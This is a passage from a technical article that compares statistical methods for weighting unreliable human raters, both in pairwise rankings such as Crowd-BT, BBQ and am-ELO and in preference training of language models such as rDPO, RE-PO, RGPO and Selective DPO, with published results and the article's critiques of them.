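Allowing the model to reverse raters' votes brings back the sign problem. In Crowd-BT, reversing the ranking and replacing every $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ does not change the probability of any vote. Chen and colleagues therefore start the calculation from $\eta=1$ for every rater, which leads to the right order if most raters are competent. If most are not, they suggest starting from each rater's score on a few comparisons with known answers.

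The test of both starting points used 4,000 simulated labels from 100 raters comparing objects with known scores. Accuracy here is the share of all object pairs that the final ranking orders correctly.

| Average $\eta$ of the raters | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from $\eta=1$ | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
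| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

When rater reliability averaged 0.33, Crowd-BT without known answers recovered the ranking quite well but in reverse order. Five known answers per rater were enough to fix this. Five would be far too few to measure any one rater's reliability, but they only have to show whether the raters as a group are right more often than wrong.

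In am-ELO, as in GLAD, the abilities can be rescaled without changing any prediction, but in am-ELO a negative factor reverses the ranking. When Liu and colleagues ran the calculation from five random starting points without any constraint, only 40% of the pairs of rankings agreed. This would happen if two runs ended with one order and three with its reverse, since 4 of the 10 possible pairs would then match.

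They therefore require the abilities to sum to 1, which rules out the reversed solution if the true abilities have a positive sum. Like Bonald and Combes's rule that average reliability exceeds one half, this assumes that competent raters outweigh contrary ones. The constraint also sets the scale of the abilities. With 42 raters, the average is 1/42, or about 0.024, so an ability of 0.02 doesn't indicate a poor rater. BBQ needs no such constraint because $q$ can't be negative, but if most raters were contrary, it would produce a reversed ranking and have no way to correct it.

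### How much do rankings gain?

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT with 624 crowdworkers, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. The workers made 12,728 comparisons among 491 documents with known reading levels from 1 to 12, and each could make at most 40. With the same moderate regularization for every method, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, against 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model lowered accuracy to 66.9%. An older model that gives each rater a noise level reached 68.6%. Like am-ELO, it treats poor raters as less sensitive to the gap between items, but it can't reverse their votes.

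Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the workers were perfect. The workers were relatively good, but each made only about 20 judgements, so many of these perfect scores probably reflect a lack of data.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, compared methods on the same reading dataset. They measured Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Bradley–Terry scored 0.340, Crowd-BT 0.354, and three versions of a model that multiplies the gap by the rater's ability scored 0.368 to 0.375. Modelling the raters helped a little in both studies, but a different rater model worked best in each. Xie and colleagues also give a proof that, if raters differ and the model describes them correctly, estimating their abilities gives more precise scores than treating them as equal.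 The proof applies in the limit of very many votes, so it doesn't establish whether 20 votes per rater are enough.

A company that assigns work to paid raters can also choose who votes on what. Chen and colleagues choose each new comparison and its rater together, based on how much the vote is expected to reveal about the candidates' scores and the rater's reliability. In simulations, a procedure that ignored what votes could reveal about raters improved quickly at first and then got worse, because it assigned too many comparisons to bad raters. On the reading task, the full procedure used 3% of the labels to reach about 63% accuracy, which is 90% of the best accuracy of 69.8%. A random ranking gets half of the pairs right.

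Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous language models the same question and vote for the better answer. The dataset contains 33,000 conversations from 13,000 IP addresses, collected between April and June 2023. They kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 raters and 4,321 votes on 20 models. This excluded about 87% of the votes and nearly all of the raters.

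The usual Elo calculation updates two models' scores after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Liu and colleagues avoid this by fitting all votes at once, in one version treating raters as equally able and in another estimating each rater's ability. They report AUC, the probability that a method assigns a higher chance of winning to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. It was 0.749 for the usual Elo calculation, 0.750 for the fit with equal raters and 0.758 for the fit with estimated abilities. The difference between the two fits, 0.008, measures the effect of rater abilities and is about the size of the reported uncertainty of each figure, 0.007.

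The results with simulated bad raters look much better. The team altered the votes of up to half the raters in one of four ways: reversing every win, turning every vote into a tie, randomly changing each win to a tie or a loss, or mixing these three changes. Turning every vote into a tie hardly affected any ranking. In the other three cases, am-ELO's rankings were about 30% as inconsistent with the original ranking as those from the other ranking methods. Flagging raters with negative ability identified the altered ones with an F1 score of up to 90%, a measure that combines the share of flagged raters who were bad with the share of bad raters who were flagged. Raising the threshold to 0.005, about a fifth of the average ability, increased the score to as much as 95%.

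However, the test created its "random" raters by changing their votes so that the original winner never won. These raters were contrary on average rather than guessing, so they usually got a negative ability. A rater who flips coins should have an ability near zero, and chance will push the estimate above zero about half the time. The test therefore shows that am-ELO can find raters who vote against the consensus, but it is weaker evidence that am-ELO can find raters who don't read the responses.

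### Finding the best candidate with BBQ

BBQ's main practical advantage is that it has a simple EM calculation. In the E-step, it computes the chance that each vote was a judgement and not a guess. If $y$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the vote, that chance is

$$\gamma=\frac{q\,y}{q\,y+(1-q)/2}$$

For a rater with $q=0.8$ and a gap of 1, a vote for the better candidate has $\gamma=0.85$ and a vote for the worse one has $\gamma=0.68$. The M-step then re-estimates the candidates' scores with each vote counted as $\gamma$ votes, and re-estimates the rater's $q$ as roughly the average of her $\gamma$ values. A prior adds the equivalent of ten votes to that average, nine of them real judgements:

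$$q=\frac{\sum\gamma+9}{n+10}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes the rater cast. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, whereas a badly tuned gradient method can make it steadily worse.

The prior has a strong effect on raters with short records. Suppose a rater flips a coin on 36 comparisons, each between candidates whose scores differ by 2, and picks the better candidate in half of them. If the candidates' scores stay fixed, her estimated $q$ settles at about 0.55, even though her true value is 0. BBQ gives her votes less weight than other raters' votes, but the weight is still well above zero.

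Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Crowd-BT and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model, which has a prior on the candidates' scores but treats raters as equal. They repeatedly drew random samples of raters from each dataset and checked how often each method ranked the correct candidate first. They treated the full-data ranking as correct for most datasets, but used external leaderboards for the public HUMAINE dataset and their own image data.

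In the image data, raters saw an original image and two compressed versions and chose the one that looked more like the original. The candidates were 28 compression methods. Fifty raters had passed tests of their eyesight and screen and completed training comparisons, and 62 had not.

| Data | Votes per rater | Bayesian Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, HUMAINE | 53 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
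| Language models, MT-Bench | 52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images, screened raters | 40 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Images, unscreened raters | 33 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Images, all raters | 36 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

BBQ helps most with unscreened raters. With screened raters, who are more uniformly good, it gains only one percentage point over the model that treats all raters equally. Of the two datasets about language models, HUMAINE shows an equally small gain and MT-Bench has no room for improvement.

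Screening raters helped more than weighting their votes. The two groups of image raters cast almost the same number of votes, yet the equal-rater model did far better with screened raters than BBQ did with unscreened ones. Adding the unscreened votes to the screened ones lowered the equal-rater model's accuracy from 99% to 75%. BBQ stayed above 99%, but the extra votes didn't help it find the best candidate.

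The methods ranked the full set of candidates about equally well. With unscreened raters, Kendall's tau was 0.843 for BBQ, 0.837 for Bayesian Bradley–Terry and 0.838 for Crowd-BT, so each method put about 92% of pairs in the right order. With 28 candidates there are 378 pairs, and swapping the best two changes tau by only 0.005. A method can therefore pick the wrong winner most of the time and still order the other candidates about as well as the other methods do. The difference between methods matters for identifying the best model, but hardly at all for telling whether a model is in the top ten.

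The BBQ and Crowd-BT formulas are equivalent for every rater who is at least as good as chance, so BBQ's lead doesn't show that it is better to treat bad votes as guesses than as reversals. The lead has to come from the priors, the fitting method, or the treatment of raters below chance. The comparison also used Google Research's implementation of Crowd-BT, which Aczel and colleagues describe as a simplified version of the original.

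BBQ's advantage over the equal-rater model depends on the priors. On the combined image data, strengthening the prior that pulls the candidates' scores together raised the equal-rater model from about 76% to between 99.5% and 100%, as good as BBQ, but slightly lowered Kendall's tau, from 0.924 to about 0.905. On another image dataset, the same change raised the equal-rater model from about 56% to 72%, and BBQ kept a small lead. Aczel and colleagues ran this check on only these two datasets and not on the unscreened raters alone, where BBQ's lead was largest.

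BBQ authors Aczel and Theis also had a commercial interest in the result. They disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, which sells rankings and rater-quality evaluation based on Bradley–Terry models, and that Mabyduck paid for the study that produced the image data.

### Raters who favour one side

A guess need not be a fair coin flip. A rater who isn't sure may click the response on the left, or choose the one with the nicer formatting. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, replace the coin flip with a response to such features. If $g$ is the probability that the rater judges quality, she votes for $i$ with probability

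$$P=g\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-g)\,\sigma(r\cdot x)$$

If position is the only feature, $x$ is 1 when candidate $i$ is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and $r$ is how strongly the rater prefers the left. With several features, $x$ and $r$ become lists of numbers. If $r=0$, the formula is the same as BBQ's.

When the quality gap is 1, a rater with $g=0.6$ and $r=2$ picks the better candidate 79% of the time if it is on the left but only 49% of the time if it is on the right. If the order is random, her average accuracy is 64%, exactly what BBQ predicts for a rater with $q=0.6$. BBQ can therefore describe her overall accuracy without modelling the bias, but it can't identify which of her votes are more reliable. If two candidates are equally good, a vote for the right-hand one has an 86% chance of being a judgement of quality, compared with 46% for a vote for the left-hand one.

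Bugakova and colleagues tested their model, factorBT, by returning to the reading data and adding simulated workers who always chose the first text, up to one for each real worker. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy stayed stable. It was also the most accurate before they added any simulated workers, which suggests that some of the real workers had a position bias.

The team, who worked at the search company Yandex, also ran a test with search results. Workers on Yandex's crowdsourcing platform compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page for the same query. Google should win easily, but workers could recognize Yandex's design and might favour it. When the team added workers who always chose the left side, factorBT's estimate again stayed stable. In another dataset, where Yandex should have won, they added some workers who always chose the left and others who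 always chose Yandex. Both factorBT and Crowd-BT still ranked Yandex first, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, although it has no term for bias. The team could not explain this and called for further study.

Estimating each rater's biases also takes many votes. In a simulation with 40 votes per rater and two irrelevant features, the correlation between the estimated and true strength of each bias was only about 0.5. The correlation was higher, at 0.81, for estimates of how often raters judged quality.

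One also has to know in advance that a feature is irrelevant. An answer's position is clearly irrelevant, but a longer answer may contain something useful. Treating length as a bias would then discount votes the rater had good reasons for.

### What public leaderboards do

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, publishes such a leaderboard. It says that its rankings are "shaped by all of our votes" and that it computes them with the Bradley–Terry model, adding features to control for style. Like factorBT, this separates irrelevant features from quality. Arena does not mention weighting individual voters when it explains how a vote affects the rankings.

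LMArena's documentation instead describes ways to prevent bias and detect suspicious voting. It says that anonymous comparisons, changing prompts and rotating users reduce bias. LMSYS (2024), the organization that started the site, said in its policy that its methods for computing ratings and identifying anomalous users were public. In a later policy, LMArena (2025) also points to open-source code that lets outsiders check the rankings, and promises to record changes of method in a public log.

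Some leaderboards weight raters. According to Aczel and colleagues, CLIC, an image compression competition, uses Google Research's simplified version of Crowd-BT.

Weighting every voter would be difficult on a site like Arena. The 2023 dataset has about 2.5 conversations per IP address, and an address isn't always one person. Under BBQ's prior, a voter with three votes would still have a $q$ of at least $9/13=0.69$ even if all three looked like pure guesses. Requiring at least 50 votes per voter, as Liu and colleagues did, makes the estimates more reliable but discards most of the data.

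Short records are also a problem when someone tries to manipulate the ranking. A person who casts 1,000 votes for one model from a single address leaves a record long enough for any of these methods to use. If she spreads the votes over 500 addresses, each has only two, and a reliability estimate for each one would be almost useless. The site would have to look for patterns across addresses, such as unusually similar votes or a sudden burst of votes for one model.

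## How does rater reliability enter the training of a model?

Training data usually lacks the many repeated votes that protect a ranking from errors, and a neural network can memorize wrong labels. Developers can change how a doubtful label enters the loss or remove it before training. Some methods identify doubtful labels from how raters vote on the same comparisons, while others use the model being trained to check the labels.

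### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much label errors harm training. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, introduced errors into a chosen share of them, and trained a small language model on the result with DPO. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those the same model gave before DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45% but did harm at 50%.

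This pattern makes sense in terms of a rater's margin over guessing, $2p-1$. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% reduces the margin from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the margin from 0.2 to 0. *RE-PO* cites the steeper losses as a reason for more robust training but doesn't mention that they occur only at very high error rates. InstructGPT's screened raters, with an estimated reliability of 0.84, would have an error rate of 16%, well below that range.

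Gao and colleagues tested errors that were purely random, errors concentrated on close comparisons, and errors from inaccurate scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. They did not test a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, which the model could learn as if it were quality. Their language model had 770 million parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

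Gao and colleagues found that strengthening DPO's penalty for drifting away from the reference model generally did not reduce the damage from noisy labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that DPO did need a very strong penalty when labels were unreliable, because otherwise the model improved at first and then got worse. But the strong penalty also prevented the large changes that the model needed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a theoretical analysis by Im and Li in which noisier labels also make a model generalize less well.

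### Shrink the loss, soften the target or model the flip

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.8 prefers the short answer about rice. Let $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ be the probability that the model currently gives to her choice. The simplest way to express doubt is to multiply the loss by a weight $w$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{weight}}=-w\log p$$

For any positive weight, this loss keeps falling as $p$ rises, so it is lowest at $p=1$. A weight of 0.6 reduces the label's influence on training but doesn't change that minimum to $p=0.6$. Weights affect the probability the model learns only when labels conflict. If the model can't distinguish two comparisons, and their labels point in opposite directions with weights of 0.9 and 0.6, it will learn a probability of $0.9/1.5=60\%$ for the first label.

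A soft target does tell the model how sure to be:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{soft}}=-t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at $p=t$. With a target of 0.6, the model should give the label a probability of 60%. If it gives a higher probability, training lowers it.

The third approach models the chance that someone recorded the opposite of the true preference, as in the formula from Luo and colleagues:

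$$\mathcal L_{\text{flip}}=-\log\big(q\,p+(1-q)(1-p)\big)$$

For a single label with $q$ above one half, the loss is again lowest at $p=1$. But the label has little effect when the model strongly disagrees with it, because a flipped label is then the more likely explanation.

We can compare these losses by their pull, meaning how strongly a label pushes the quality gap towards the recorded choice. The pull is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, which in DPO is $1-p$. The last column of the table describes many similar comparisons in which accurate labels would favour one kind of response 90% of the time, but a random fifth of the labels are flipped. The recorded labels then favour it only $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of the time.

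| Loss | Pull at $p=10\%$ | Pull at $p=50\%$ | Pull at $p=90\%$ | Where the model settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 74% |
| Loss multiplied by 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 74% |
| Soft target of 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 64% |
| Flip model with $q=0.8$ | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 90% |
| rDPO with a flip rate of 20% | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 90% |

Giving every label the same weight doesn't change which model minimizes the training loss. Soft targets make the model underconfident, because the recorded labels already disagree more than they should and softening them adds to the disagreement. Soft targets make more sense after a majority vote, where they can restore the disagreement that the vote discarded.

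The last row is a method from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels are flipped, rDPO subtracts the contribution that flips are expected to make:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log p+\varepsilon\log(1-p)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. Every label, including the wrong ones, pulls harder than in DPO. The stronger pull of the correct labels cancels that of the wrong ones only on average. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as with perfect labels, and 25 times as many at 40%. The pull also stays positive at $p=1$, so if a network can memorize its labels, the loss keeps rewarding wider gaps without limit.

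rDPO requires a known flip rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues choose by cross-validation in practice. The same rate applies to the whole dataset, so the method can't distinguish careful raters from careless ones. Giving each rater her own rate would give less reliable raters more influence. At $p=10\%$, a label from a rater with a reliability of 0.6 would have a pull of 2.9, more than twice that of a label from a rater with a reliability of 0.8. Correcting this would require an additional weight.

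Another test of a loss is how much influence a label has when the model is extremely confident that the label is wrong. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) requires a flipped label's influence to vanish as that confidence grows, and proves that Dr. DPO, an earlier robust loss, fails this test. With $q=0.8$, the pull in the flip model peaks at 0.33 when $p$ is one third, then falls to 0.21 when $p$ is 10% and 0.03 when $p$ is 1%. This protects the model from absurd labels, but it also means that a correct label can do little to fix a model's confident mistake.

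### RE-PO uses the model as a second rater

RE-PO, short for Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, applies the flip model with a separate reliability $\eta$ for each rater. It is essentially Crowd-BT with a language model's implied preferences in place of the candidates' scores. Like Dawid–Skene, it uses EM. In the E-step, it calculates the probability that a label is correct, given the rater's reliability and the model's current opinion:

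$$w=\frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

In the M-step, RE-PO trains the language model with $w$ as a soft target, so the loss is $-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$. It also sets each rater's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels. Recalculating that average over the whole dataset after every update would be slow, so RE-PO instead moves each reliability a tenth of the way towards the rater's average in the current batch.

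RE-PO can estimate reliability even when every comparison has only one label, because it checks each label against the model's prediction, which draws on labels from other comparisons. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to one response in each of ten comparisons, and the rater chooses that response in eight. If her reliability starts at 0.8, her labels have a $w$ of 0.97 when she agrees with the model and 0.31 when she disagrees, so her new reliability is 0.84. Repeating the calculation brings it to 0.875. This is higher than her 80% agreement rate because even a perfect rater would be expected to agree with these predictions only 90% of the time.

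*RE-PO* proves that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities, but the proof assumes unlimited labels and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice, the model has to learn those preferences from the same raters. At the start of DPO training, the model is identical to the reference model, so $p$ is 50% for every label and doesn't help distinguish right labels from wrong ones. It becomes informative only as the model learns from all the labels, including the wrong ones.

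If most raters favour long responses, the model may learn the same preference, and raters' reliability is then estimated from their agreement with it. A careful rater who ignores length could end up with a reliability of 0.5 and no influence. The same can happen with Dawid–Skene, but here the bias comes through the model. Some alternatives to DPO, such as SimPO, don't use a reference model, so the starting model's tendencies affect the label weights from the first batch.

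The paper acknowledges that RE-PO might treat wrong labels as reliable if the starting model were badly misaligned. To test the reliability estimates, the team added random errors to copies of a dataset and trained a small model on them. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, with GPT-4o's labels taken as the truth. However, the method assumes independent random errors, so this test doesn't show what happens when raters share a bias.

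### Does a wrong label push the other way?

According to *RE-PO*, the weight of a noisy label approaches 0 as the model improves, which "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference". The pull of a label in RE-PO is $w-p$, and substituting the formula for $w$ gives

$$w-p=\frac{(2\eta-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

As long as $\eta$ is above one half and $p$ is between 0 and 1, every factor is positive, so the label still pulls the model towards the recorded choice. For example, suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.8 and the model gives her label a probability of 10%. Then $w=0.08/0.26=0.31$ and the pull is $0.31-0.10=0.21$, less than a quarter of the 0.90 it would be in DPO. (Both pulls are multiplied by $\beta$ when one works with the language model's log-probabilities directly.)

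The model would eventually learn to agree with a wrong label if nothing counteracted it. With $\eta=0.8$, the odds of $w$ are always four times the odds of $p$. If the model reached its target each time before RE-PO recalculated the weight, $p$ would rise from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%. Training overcomes wrong labels because correct labels on similar comparisons have a stronger effect on the model in the opposite direction.

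A label's pull can reverse if the rater's reliability falls below one half, because RE-PO then treats her as contrary, as Crowd-BT would. It can also reverse if the weights are out of date. For example, if $w$ stays at 0.31 while other training raises $p$ to 40%, the label pulls backwards by 0.09. The published algorithm avoids this second problem by recalculating the weights for every batch.

One of the paper's examples shows how little a doubtful label can affect training. A prompt asks for only the number of the category that a text belongs to. The preferred response gives the right number followed by a long series of invented exercises, while the rejected one adds only a short explanation. RE-PO gave this label a $w$ of 0.037. If the reliability was still near its starting value of 0.9, the label's pull on the model was about 0.03, compared with almost 1 in DPO.

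### What RE-PO's experiments found

The team trained two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training data | Reliabilities estimated | Llama: DPO | Llama: RE-PO | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: RE-PO |
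|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | One for the whole dataset | 40.8% | 44.1% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| MultiPref | One for each of 227 raters | 36.7% | 41.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, with DeepSeek as the judge | One for each of 227 raters | 36.3% | 40.4% | 30.2% | 32.9% |

RE-PO's largest gain, 7.0 percentage points, came on the UltraFeedback data, which doesn't record who gave each label. RE-PO therefore treated all the labels as coming from one virtual rater with a single reliability. It could still give less weight to labels that were unlikely under the model, but it couldn't weight raters differently, so differences between raters don't explain the gain.

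That gain also depends on the starting reliability. A value of 0.9 gave the 35.5% win rate, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave 30.9%, 31.1% and 31.4%. These are still above DPO's 28.5%, but by only 2.4 to 2.9 points. In theory, the starting value shouldn't matter. The win rate also varied between 30.1% and 35.5% depending on how fast RE-PO updates the reliabilities. The team tuned both settings on the same benchmark as the main results, which probably inflates the 35.5% somewhat.

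RE-PO didn't always beat simpler methods. With SimPO training on Llama, label smoothing, which gives every label the same soft target, scored 48.1% and RE-PO scored 46.9%. However, rDPO scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO on Mistral, at 28.1%, and clearly lower on Llama, at 37.3%.

The MultiPref results are the most relevant to rater reliability. The gains of 4.4 and 3.0 points were similar with a different AI judge, although no human judges checked them. But the paper doesn't compare RE-PO with 227 reliabilities to RE-PO with one shared reliability on the same data. Since a shared reliability produced gains of 3.3 and 7.0 points on the other dataset, most or all of the improvement on MultiPref might come from discounting implausible labels, regardless of who gave them. Only that comparison could show whether estimating each rater's reliability separately helps.

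### RGPO estimates reliability before training

When several raters label each comparison, one can estimate their reliability without involving the model. Huang and colleagues do this in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They run Dawid–Skene on the votes, where the possible answers are the first response, the second response or a tie. A rater's reliability is her average chance of being right across these three answers. They then drop the likely ties and weight the remaining comparisons by agreement.

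If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, leaving out tie votes, the consistency of a comparison is

$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

The value of $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight in the loss is $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $\lambda$ controls how much the weights differ. With the default $\lambda=1$ and four equally reliable raters, a 4-to-0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3-to-1 vote 0.59 and an even split 0.50. These weights only shrink the loss, so training still pushes the model toward certainty on every comparison, however divided the raters were.

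On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that also uses an AI judge, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The results for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, were mixed. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 1.1 points, but its Arena-Hard score fell by the same amount. Huang and colleagues then removed each part of the method in turn:

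| Training method for Llama on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing the labels with Dawid–Skene, and the weights had almost no effect on their own. Other tests also suggest that the weights matter little. Using $s$ itself as the weight, which gives disputed comparisons almost no weight, produced a win rate of 35.5%, no better than DPO. The best length-controlled result, 39.1%, came from $\lambda=3$, where all weights are nearly equal (0.50 to 0.66). The worst, 36.1%, came from $\lambda=0.5$, where they differ most. Arena-Hard scores instead peaked at $\lambda=1$, so some of this variation may be chance.

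Dawid–Skene may help mainly by removing comparisons. It classified 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% for a majority vote, leaving about a fifth fewer comparisons for training. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO also trains about a fifth faster, which the smaller dataset would explain. As a check, they trained on data without the labels that raters had marked as unsure. This raised the length-controlled win rate only to 36.1%, but it removed just 4% of the labels. A better check would have dropped the same number of comparisons as RGPO, starting with those that had the closest votes.

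RGPO also improved results on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues instead treated all the first labels in each list as one rater's, all the second labels as another's, and so on. Llama's length-controlled win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. They argue that the positions reflect real differences in how people labelled. That may be true, but the similar gain also suggests that the method doesn't depend much on knowing who the raters are.

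RGPO's average reliability estimate for MultiPref's raters is 0.65, while most of RE-PO's estimates are close to 1. This is partly because RE-PO can attribute a disagreement to a small quality gap, whereas Dawid–Skene must treat it as an error or classify the comparison as a tie. RE-PO's estimates may also be too high because the model is trained on the same labels used to estimate reliability. If it memorizes them, its predictions will match nearly every rater's labels. Both methods found a minority of raters with much lower reliability, but Huang and colleagues attribute their low estimates mainly to raters with very few labels.

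### Removing labels without knowing the raters

Some methods look for wrong labels without any information about raters. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts. Their method, SelectiveRM, represents each prompt and response as a list of numbers $z$, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The cost of matching label $r_i$ to the prediction $\hat r_j$ for another text is

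$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the prediction fits the label. A label matches closely if the model predicts the same label for a similar text. SelectiveRM finds the set of matches that is closest overall while covering a fixed share of the data, such as 80%, and trains only on those. It leaves out labels that disagree with the model's predictions for similar texts.

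Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on ratings of single responses. They reduced the ratings to good or bad and flipped 20% of the training labels. On NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.066 with the best of 15 rival methods and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On a safety dataset, the corresponding errors were 0.089, 0.062 and 0.057. These tests show that SelectiveRM can find artificial errors that conflict with the labels around them. A bias towards longer responses would not create such conflicts, and Pan and colleagues note that their assumption may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern.

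In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight existing reward models to check the human labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. On 7% of the comparisons, no reward model agreed with the human label, and on another 19% only one to three did. The team then had three people judge a sample. Of the sampled labels that no reward model agreed with and at least two of the three people rejected, 64% were clear mistakes. For example, one labeller preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog what it wanted for Christmas over one that suggested a bed and toys.

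Yeh and colleagues automatically cleaned the original data with a method based on this analysis, then trained a Llama model on the cleaned data. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data. Counting ties as successes makes that figure less impressive, because even two identical models would score above 50%.

The committee's results are much less clear outside the 7%. Removing every comparison on which fewer than four reward models agreed with the label would discard 39% of the harmlessness data but only 21% of the helpfulness data. In the harmlessness data, the three people often judged both responses to be bad, so many of those labels were forced choices and not mistakes. Reward models can also share biases, since developers often train them on similar data. Even when the whole committee disagrees with a label, the disagreement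 may therefore reflect those biases and a rater who simply has different taste.

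## Should hard comparisons count for less in training?

A filter that removes labels to which the model assigns low probability will also remove some hard comparisons whose labels are correct. Some researchers remove hard comparisons on purpose, because training on them can make the model worse. Whether it helps to give a hard comparison less weight depends on why it is hard.

### Near-ties, uncheckable answers and limits of the model

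Two news summaries that differ by one synonym are nearly tied, so each label is almost a coin flip. Giving these labels a low weight does little harm, but it slows the reward model in learning which differences don't matter. Suppose the model has learned to score one of the synonyms higher, by a gap of 1. It then predicts that 73% of raters will choose that summary. If the labels are evenly split, their average gradient pulls the gap back towards zero with a size of 0.23 (0.73 − 0.5). A low weight makes this correction smaller.

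The parking fine answers are hard to compare because most raters can't check them. If the raters believe the invented regulation, a low weight on their labels reduces the effect of their mistake on the model. But a weight based on disagreement would be high, because the raters agree. Even if someone knew to lower the weight, the model would still not learn to reject invented regulations.

Other comparisons are easy for people but too hard for the model being trained. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, and one of the two programs crashes when the list is empty. Any competent programmer would choose the other program, but a small language model may fail to detect the difference. It can then fit the label only by memorizing it or by relying on something irrelevant, such as the length of the comments. Giving the comparison a low weight may suit this model, but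 it would waste a correct label when training a larger one.

### Selective DPO drops the hardest half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that comparisons too difficult for a model's capacity make training worse even when the labels are right. Their method, Selective DPO, measures difficulty by validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a comparison that the model did not train on. They split the data in half at random, train a model on each half and use it to score the other half. They do this three times, training six models in total, and average the three scores each comparison receives. They then keep the easiest comparisons and train on them in order from easy to hard.

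To check that this measures something stable, the team recorded when four language models learned to tell the responses apart in 300 test comparisons. The order was similar across ten runs of each model with different training data, and its correlation with validation loss was about 0.93. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback, keeping the easiest 50% gave the following win rates:

| Training method | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama: Arena-Hard |
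|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| DPO with suspicious labels reversed | 15.4% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| DPO with soft targets of 0.6 | 15.2% | 10.2% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| WPO, a variant of DPO | 24.4% | 16.7% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 17.0% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

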